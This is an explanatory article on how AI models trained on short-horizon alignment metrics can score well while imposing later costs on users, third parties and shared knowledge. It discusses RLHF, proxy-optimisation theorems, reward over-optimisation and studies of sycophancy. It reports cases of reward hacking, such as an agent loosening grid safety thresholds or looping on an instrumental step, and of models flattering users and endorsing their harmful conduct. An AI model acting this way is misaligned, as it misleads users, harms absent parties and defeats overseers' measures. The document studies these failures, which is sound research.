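# How AI systems can score well on local alignment metrics while imposing costs on the future, on other people and on shared knowledge

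## What a local alignment metric measures and what it leaves out

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals people want it to. For chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers work on this problem largely by scoring what the system writes and training it towards higher scores. Most of these scores cover only one response, one reader and a few minutes. A score like this is a *local alignment metric*, a measure of how well a system does what people want, computed over a limited span of time, people and effects. Its *measurement boundary* is the limit of what it records. An *exported cost* is a cost that the system causes outside that boundary. The score can rise while exported costs grow.

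### How developers train and score an assistant

An assistant starts out as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the *preference model* (or reward model), to predict which response a contractor would choose. Finally, GPT-3 generated new responses, the preference model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring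 responses more likely. Using human comparisons as a training reward in this way is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

In the usual formulation, the preference model gives each prompt x and response y a number r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The scoring function r takes only the text of the prompt and the response as inputs. The score can reflect what the reader does with the answer next month, or how it affects somebody else, only as far as a labeller guessed at these effects while reading.

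InstructGPT's labellers could not see the context in which anyone would read a response, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. They were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. By the labellers' standards, the method worked well. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the method fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

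Most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), although they disclose little about the process. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) mentions upvotes on Reddit and the judgements of other AI models as alternatives to comparisons by hired labellers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate preference model. This simplifies the engineering, but the comparisons still determine what is measured and what is left out.

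Written principles seem to offer a way to widen what a local metric covers, because they can name people and effects that no labeller would think of. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model critiques and revises its own responses against a list of principles, and the critiques supply the training signal. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks the model to be helpful to society as well as to users, and to care about users' "deep interests" as distinct from pleasing them. Anthropic also warns that the model's behaviour may fall short of the text. OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for the model to pursue on its own, since the company would otherwise be ruling on morality for everyone. In one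 example there, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, and a response that dwells on the need to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation. There are respectable reasons for that rule, but a test of compliance with it doesn't measure the plan's effects on smokers.

Even a broad principle must be applied with limited information. OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with a response. Anyone who grades the response from its text knows no more. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) similarly object that methods like Constitutional AI still mostly judge isolated outputs.

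For mathematics and similar tasks, developers often replace human opinion with an automatic check of the final answer. This removes the labeller's biases but can further narrow what the metric measures. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems with a reward tied to answers in a box. They then asked for answers in a different format, marked with hash signs. Before the training, 95.45% of responses gave the answer in that format. After it, the share fell by between 35 and 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. A score for correct boxed answers could not detect that the models in those four runs had become worse at following the user's current request.

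Developers also test the finished model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists fixed sets of test prompts, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests and A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares ratings and usage. Behaviour evaluations are scripted prompts that check for particular conduct. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an early collection of prompts for testing whether a model follows each principle in the Model Spec, and the company has since released a suite that covers as many of the Spec's assertions as it can with a small number of examples.

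| Method | Boundary in time | Boundary in people | Kinds of effect it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a labeller | The minutes spent reading | Usually one paid labeller | Quality visible in the text, under the developer's instructions |
| Preference model score | None beyond the comparisons | The pool of labellers, by imitation | Features of the text that predict a labeller's choice |
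| Critique against written principles | One response or conversation | Anyone the principles name, as far as the text reveals them | Breaches of a principle that show in the text |
| Automatic answer check | The end of the task | Nobody | Whether the final answer passes |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The moment of the click | Users who choose to click | Whether the user liked the response |
| A/B test | The length of the trial | A small sample of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage |
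| Behaviour evaluation | The length of the scenario | The people written into the scenario | Conduct for which someone wrote a test |

Of these, the usage figures in an A/B test can cover the longest period, since a company can keep a trial running. But a longer trial still measures only usage. Denton and colleagues point out that recommender platforms had already moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term retention, and that retention often failed to reflect harms such as addiction, or made them worse.

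### Externalities and internalities

In economics, an *externality* is an effect of a decision on people who took no part in it and whose interests the decision-maker did not consider. The modern treatment goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who observed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that an activity's private return can differ from its return to society. For example, sparks from a railway engine burn the woods beside the track, and the railway's accounts omit the loss. Pigou's remedy, in its textbook form, is a tax equal to the damage, so that the railway decides as if it owned the woods.

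In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected to treating such cases as one party harming another, because each party interferes with the other. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the question is which harm to avoid. Who bears the cost depends on whether the confectioner has a right to make noise or the doctor has a right to quiet. Coase argued that if the two could bargain freely, they would agree on the more valuable use of the premises whoever held the right, and the right would determine only who paid whom. When bargaining is expensive, the allocation of rights can determine how the premises are used.

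Both points apply to AI assistants. Suppose a resident asks an assistant to write a letter objecting to a block of flats planned next door. The letter is accurate and persuasive, and the council refuses permission. The resident keeps the light in the kitchen, and the people who would have rented the flats must look elsewhere. If the flats had been built, the resident would have lost the light instead. Calling either loss "the externality" assumes a view about who was entitled to what. The prospective tenants also cannot bargain with the resident, because nobody knows yet who they are.

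An *internality* is a cost that a person's present choice imposes on the same person later. Smoking is the standard example. A later cost does not always make the choice a mistake. Someone who lets an assistant write all their spreadsheet formulas may lose the skill and be glad to be rid of it. Denton and colleagues discuss this as a problem of paternalism, since standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. A rating given at the time of use does not show whether the user foresaw the later cost or would have accepted it.

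### Direct and social alignment

A claim that a system is aligned needs to specify whom it is aligned with. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct and social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever its effects on third parties. It has *social alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two is externalities, which the paper defines as effects on others who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated.

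Their examples show how much the type of alignment failure depends on what the operator wants. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and removes race from the data to avoid bias, but the program picks up names and addresses that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and keeps using it after learning that it increases political polarisation, which is a failure of social alignment. In a variation, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and the same system with the same effect now counts as a failure of direct alignment too, because he specified his goal too narrowly.

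The scheme is harder to apply to a chat product, which has at least three parties: the model's developer, the operator and the user. The operator may be a company that builds on someone else's model, and Ouyang and colleagues note that such a company might want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which those people might not want. Any later harm to the user is an internality, meaning a harm that people's choices cause to themselves. It is hardly a textbook externality, because the user agreed to the interaction, but direct alignment with the operator does nothing to prevent it.

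*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment on an issue as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group, human or artificial, hold incompatible goals. The score therefore depends on who is included in the group. In the planning letter example, if the assistant shares the resident's goal and the group contains only those two, misalignment is zero. Adding two would-be tenants who want the flats built raises it to 0.67, because four of the six possible pairs now conflict, although the assistant has not changed. An agent with no goal on the issue conflicts with nobody under this measure, so a person who will be made worse off but has not heard about it adds no conflict.

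Korinek and Balwit aim to count externalities and then strike the balance that society would choose, which need not mean reducing them to zero. Society permits competing companies to inflict heavy losses on each other, and a system that displaces some jobs may create enough value to be worth having. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a tool for scientific discovery helps far more people than its developer could charge.

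### The accounting

One line of bookkeeping holds these ideas together:

total effect = measured effect + later effects on the user + effects on others + effects on shared knowledge

Shared knowledge means the stock of facts, explanations and varied ideas that everyone draws on. Damage to it ultimately harms people too, so an effect counted in the last term must not be counted again in the two before it. The last three terms can be positive or negative.

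Suppose a new version of an assistant raises the measured effect by 5 units (the figures are invented). If later effects on users worsen by 2 and effects on others by 4, the total falls by 1. If those two terms improve by 1 each, the total rises by 7. The developer sees +5 in both cases and can't tell whether the total rose without at least a rough idea of the other terms. Sometimes that idea is easy to form. When someone converts a recipe from ounces to grams, for example, it is fair to assume that hardly anything happens beyond what is measured. The local score is also a good guide wherever the other terms tend to move with it. Whether they do is an empirical question, though in formal models of an objective that omits some attributes, hard optimisation can reduce the omitted ones.

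The identity keeps track of effects but does not supply a common unit for them. Somebody has to choose weights to add a user's saved hour to a stranger's lost home. Korinek and Balwit describe standard options, including a utilitarian sum that counts everyone equally and a Rawlsian rule that looks only at the person who is worst off. They also recall Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general procedure, short of letting one person dictate, turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking. They respond that people still broadly agree on many comparisons, and that a system can at least respect those rankings. This is often enough to tell whether an unmeasured term is a cost, but it will seldom yield a precise total.

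### Rating errors and exported costs

A good score can conceal two different failures, which discussions of AI often confuse. In a *rating error*, the score is wrong even for the slice the metric covers. For example, a user asks whether a houseplant is safe for cats, the assistant wrongly says it is, and the reassured user clicks thumbs-up. The falsehood was already in the response when the user rated it. With an *exported cost*, the score can be right for that slice while the loss falls outside it. The resident who gave the planning letter a thumbs-up made no mistake, because the letter was accurate and did its job. The difference between the two is whether a perfectly informed judge, looking at the same response for the same person at the same moment, would overturn the rating. Such a judge would overturn the rating of the houseplant answer but uphold the rating of the letter.

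How often rating errors occur, and in which direction, depends on the raters and their instructions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one, and that training therefore rewards assertion. Its evidence is earlier work on text summaries, which is narrow support for a claim about answers in general. InstructGPT had the opposite problem. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Better instructions and better-informed raters can reduce both kinds of error, but they would not help the prospective tenants, because even the most careful rater of the letter would never meet them.

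One episode shows how local metrics can both miss problems in a model's responses and leave out later effects on users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with and validated users beyond what the facts or a fair judgement supported. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and A/B tests indicated that users liked the new version. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The thumbs-up data may well have been accurate, since they record what users like and users apparently did like the update. But they did not measure any later harm from validating users' anger or impulsive plans. The offline behaviour tests missed the flattery in the responses because no deployment test looked for it. A test for sycophancy would fill that gap, but it would still not measure what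 happens to users afterwards.

"Exported" describes only where a cost falls. A model can export a cost without having a hidden aim and without its developer knowing about it. People disagree about whether such a cost counts as misalignment, but the cost is the same size either way.

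## How optimising an incomplete objective drains what it omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the conditions under which optimising a metric worsens the effects it ignores. In the model, a system acts on the world on a person's behalf, but its objective includes only some of the things the person values, and all of those things compete for limited resources. If the system optimises that objective for long enough, it takes resources away from everything the objective leaves out.

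### The model and its two theorems

The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The system receives a *proxy*, a measurable quantity to optimise in place of U. The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The system then changes the state continuously, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

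By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which could then raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled. This holds even if the person cares far more about the omitted attribute, because the proxy gives it no weight. The outcome may still be harmless if the floor is tolerable.

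Theorem 2 is about how bad the final state can get. Under a condition on U and C, for any level of utility, however low, completely optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to that level or lower if some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*, meaning here that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In other words, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

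The compactness condition fails, for example, when two goods always trade one for one and the person cares only about their total, which cannot exceed 10. A state with 1,000 of one good and −990 of the other is then as acceptable as five of each, so a system that maximises one good does no damage. Damage requires the trade to get worse as it continues, either because extra units of the measured good add less utility or because they use up more of the resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine these two effects in a quantity they call *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. Under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows.

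### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the proxy is A + B. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative numbers and a minimum of zero for every attribute.

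| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78) | 4 | 17.6 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, A and B are scarce, and a small increase in A lowers C by only about 0.3 times as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5), it lowers C by an equal amount, and at (7, 7, 1, 1), by about seven times as much. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy and subtracts nearly 1.9 from utility.

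Utility does rise at first, so a team that checked the system at the second row, even with a perfect measure of all four attributes, would find a gain of 2.4 and approve the proxy. Utility stays at or above its starting value until the proxy has covered about 94% of the distance to its maximum. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the turning point. Utility ends about a fifth below its starting value. The unlimited losses of Theorem 2 can't occur here because no attribute can go below zero.

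Choosing a different pair of attributes would not help, because every pair leads to a final utility of 14.1 from this starting point. A proxy of C + D would lower utility from the first step, since C and D are already plentiful.

The early gains also depend on the path the system takes. The model allows the system to waste resources, so it could move from the first row straight to (2.1, 2.1, 0, 0), where the proxy has risen by 5% and utility has fallen to 4.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that the optimisation is *efficient*, meaning that the system reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as it needs to in order to increase the measured ones.

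The model contains only one person, so applying it to cases where outsiders lose requires some care. Suppose the company running the recommender cares only about A and B. By the company's standards, the final state is the best possible, with utility up from 4 to 14.1. The users and their community have lost all 13.6 units of diversity and well-being they began with. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the system has direct alignment without social alignment. The theorems still apply if U represents what society values.

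### When the omitted goods survive

The argument depends on scarcity. Suppose the recommender starts at (2, 2, 2, 2), where the squares sum to only 16 and most of the resource is idle. The system can raise A and B to 6.78 each without touching C or D, and utility rises from 8 to 17.6. If it continues to the maximum of the proxy, C and D still fall to zero and utility drops to 14.1, but that is above the starting value of 8. A badly run service may therefore be better off with an incomplete proxy than with no optimisation.

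The draining also requires that the system can reduce the omitted goods separately from the measured ones. Suppose instead that C always equals A and D always equals B. Maximising A + B then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. If only D is tied to B, D is protected, but the system drains C to zero and utility ends at 16.3. In practice, such ties can come from shared causes. For example, an assistant's careful reasoning may improve both the accuracy of an answer, which the metric covers, and its coherence, which the metric may not.

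The third requirement is strong optimisation driven entirely by the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder case using a classic economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's actual goals, which the agent has partly absorbed. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the weights were

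λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

Suppose two qualities are equally important, with r = w = 1, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is one half. The ideal split of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50, but the agent spends 80 on the measured quality and 20 on the unmeasured one, so total quality falls about 5%, from 14.1 to 13.4. As λ approaches 1, the unmeasured quality gets almost no effort and the total approaches 10. The omission still causes neglect, but the amount of neglect depends on λ, which developers would have to estimate by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

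Wang and Huang describe this neglect as structural rather than as a fault that developers could correct. They also argue that it gets worse as agents acquire more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If all pairs interact, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred create at least 5,050, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of them. They offer no experiments. They also treat any single overall score as covering just one dimension of quality, which looks too strong. Neglect depends on how many of the valued qualities affect the score, and maximising a single score equal to the designer's own utility would cause none.

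### Why objectives stay incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing an objective that omits nothing to writing a *complete contingent contract*, one that specifies an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long held that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

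People leave terms out of contracts because they do not foresee every circumstance, drafting is expensive, or no court could verify whether a term had been met. Similarly, designers of AI systems overlook side effects, limit the engineering effort they put into a reward, and lack techniques for teaching a system some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

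These reasons suggest that the omissions follow a pattern. In the recommender example, advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are expensive to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Designers working to a budget will tend to include the attributes in roughly that order. Exported costs are therefore likely to be left out, since effects that come later or fall on strangers are often among the hardest to observe.

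Some incompleteness is sensible. The parties to a contract may expect to renegotiate when they know more, and designers may plan to revise a reward in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, regular revision can prevent the loss, as can a system that leaves unmentioned attributes alone. Human contracts are also supported by courts, while a reward function has no such support. If there is a dispute over the peas, a judge can fill the gap with an implied term based on law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps in their instructions as people do. A language model may absorb some of this background from human text, which would correspond to a lower λ in Wang and Huang's model.

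### Goodhart's law and reward over-optimisation

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start optimising for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a version of the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The recommender is one example. Its metric measures A and B accurately, but optimising for it does harm by taking away from C and D.

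Error in the measure can produce the same pattern. A preference model only estimates how good a response is, so some of its scores are too high and others too low. When a developer generates thousands of responses and keeps the one with the top score, that response is likely to be one the model has overrated. The more responses the developer generates, the more the top score reflects error. *Reward over-optimisation* is the point at which further optimisation raises the proxy score while true quality declines.

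Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard early measurements of this effect in 2023. They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained the proxies on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score at first rose with the square root of the *KL divergence* and then fell. The KL divergence measures how far the optimised system's distribution of responses has moved from the original model's.

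Aouad and colleagues asked how the result depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they proved that

average gain in true quality ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term inside the braces is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit, and only more data can. The effect of data is slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%. The bound flattens out instead of turning down, so it explains why gains stop but does not by itself predict a decline.

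Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters judge pairs of responses, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score across search sizes. For the smallest proxy trained on noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of training judgements, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the figure for the √(log M) fits fell to roughly 95–96%. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a model against the proxies.

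The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same problem in RLHF, in selection among finished responses, and in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate preference model.

These experiments are good evidence that local scores become unreliable under heavy optimisation, but they concern rating errors. The gold model scores only the same text as the proxy, so even if the proxy matched it perfectly under any amount of optimisation, the system could still impose costs on the future, other people or shared knowledge.

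That limitation affects whether developers can stop in time. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The recommender's proxy gave no warning, but Aouad and colleagues found the peak for each of their proxies by using a better measure. A developer can do the same for rating errors by paying for careful judgements on a sample of responses. For exported costs, a better measure often doesn't exist yet, so Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger there.

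*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extreme case of strong optimisation, in which a highly capable agent has an objective that scores only outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about human preferences to be safe for such an agent to optimise.

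They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. A proxy based on even a little information about preferences can improve on the starting point if the optimisation is suitably restrained. In the recommender example, stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have been ideal.

The pessimistic result depends on assuming that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that knowing one outcome is good gives no information about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting preferences carry over within clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the information required would probably still be enormous. Human preferences seem to have much more structure than that. For instance, a wish to avoid blackouts covers countless outcomes.

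### Means treated as ends

A proxy can include the real goal and still fail by also rewarding a step towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how small that reward can be, using an example with three states. A *common* state earns 0 per step, an *instrumental* state earns −1, and the *goal* earns a large reward, M. From the common state, the agent can try to reach the instrumental state, but each attempt succeeds with only a small probability, ε. Once there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which returns it to the common state.

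Let M be 100 and ε be 1/50. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time stuck in the common state and averages about 1.9 per step. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except in the instrumental state, which it scores at +5 because reaching that state usually precedes success. Staying there earns 5 per step under the proxy, while completing the cycle earns about 2. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible in the example. A score of +2 for the instrumental state, one-fiftieth of the reward for the goal, would have had the same effect.

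Proxies learned from human choices are prone to this mistake. Someone may dislike vegetables but pick them over ice cream to be healthy. A standard method of learning rewards assumes that people choose only by what is good about the options themselves, so it assigns the vegetables a higher reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, from unlimited comparisons between single steps, this method can learn a reward that corresponds entirely to the future benefits people expect from each state.

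Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble where an agent can rarely reach the real goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. A 2018 experiment provides some evidence. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

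Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the usual treatment, patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward learned from transcripts of good therapy might give credit for each short success. Since a cured patient stops coming, the highest-scoring policy could be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a well-intentioned provider would notice and correct this, but the corrected reward might then give too much credit to some other step.

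## Approval given on the spot and harm that comes later

When someone asks an assistant about a quarrel and clicks thumbs-up on the answer, the click records how comforting the answer was and how good it looked before the user has done anything about the quarrel. Training on such ratings favours answers that comfort users and look good, even if they lead to worse decisions. Denton and colleagues call this *alignment myopia*, and trace it to the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time.

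### How training amplifies a small preference

Raters do not have to like validation very much for it to take over. In the usual form of RLHF, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a number β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose every possible response to a prompt either validates the user or is candid, and the preference model scores each validating response d points higher than each candid one. The behaviour that maximises the reward minus the penalty then satisfies

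odds of validating after training = odds of validating before training × e^(d/β).

Suppose the original model validates the user half the time, and raters choose the validating response in 55% of comparisons (the figures are invented). A 55% preference corresponds to a score difference, d, of about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the trained model validates the user 88% of the time, and with β at 0.05, 98% of the time. The formula has no term for later consequences, so the result is the same whether or not the validation later harms users, for example by ending a friendship.

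By the same arithmetic, training makes a model more candid wherever raters prefer candour. If they chose the candid response in 55% of comparisons, the trained model would be candid 88% of the time. Ratings therefore do harm mainly where the comforting answer differs from good advice and the user can't tell before rating it. A programmer can run code before rating it, but someone who is told they were right to shout at a neighbour has no comparable test.

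### The user later and the absent party

The main experiments on this problem are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, printed in full in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a man's wife was six weeks pregnant. He told his parents and then his siblings about the pregnancy at a Christmas gathering at his brother's home, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. She found out and cried for the rest of Christmas. Readers of the online forum where the story appeared judged him in the wrong. GPT-4o replied that he had been as cautious as possible and should not feel guilty.

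If the man accepts that answer and doesn't apologise, his relationship with his brother may later become cooler. That harm to the man himself is an internality. The harm to his sister-in-law, who doesn't get an apology, is an externality because she took no part in the conversation and can't rate it.

The man's thumbs-up might also be a rating error, because an impartial judge reading the answer at that moment could find it unfair to her. Advice about quarrels often combines the two failures in this way. That makes it easier to address than the planning letter in the first section, because a rater with no stake in the quarrel can see part of the problem in the text.

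*ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for this kind of flattery, found that models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases, according to *When the market asks no price*. If both people in a quarrel consult an assistant, each could give it a thumbs-up while the quarrel gets harder to settle.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Earlier research mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with false statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

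The researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They measured the *action endorsement rate*, which is the share of approvals among responses that explicitly approve or disapprove of the user's action.

The abstract states that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Accounts of the study differ on what this means, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. The article's chart labels each model with its distance from a human rate of 39% on general advice questions, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reads these distances as 38 to 55 percentage points. The counts in the 2025 version confirm this reading. Among responses that gave a verdict, humans approved in 39.1% and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of about 87%. The average gap is about 48 points, as the article's main text gives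 it, and the models' approval rate was more than twice the human rate. If 49% were a relative increase, the average model would have approved only about 58% of the time.

This rate excludes answers with no explicit verdict, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice questions and 68% of the human answers. The most consistent difference is that the models seldom told people they were wrong. They openly disapproved in only 2% to 7% of all their answers, compared with 19% for humans. Open approval varied much more among the models, from 11% to 40%, compared with 12% for humans.

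The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. They chose only posts whose writers the readers had blamed, so the human rate of clearing the writer was 0% by design. The models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases, and a model that answered at random would have cleared about half. The models therefore often disagreed with the forum, but the advice questions are better evidence that they lean towards the user.

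Another set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The average endorsement rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. This range suggests that developers' choices strongly influence sycophancy. All these tests ran between March and August 2025, so the rates are for models that are now more than a year old.

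### What validation does to a quarrel

To measure the effects on people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a scenario like the Christmas one and read a response that either approved of their conduct or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The approving version was realistic, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when given the same conversations.

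Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour. They also rated the response and how likely they were to return to the same source for similar advice. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Scenario, tone varied | Scenario, stated source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
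|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat was closest to ordinary use and showed the smallest effects. Approval from the model reduced participants' willingness to make amends by about 10% and raised their likelihood of returning by about 13%. Participants also trusted the approving model more. A developer who compared the two versions on trust or likelihood of returning would have chosen the approving model, even though it left people less willing to make amends.

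Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This analysis was exploratory, but its results are harder to dismiss than ratings on a scale because participants had to write the apologies themselves.

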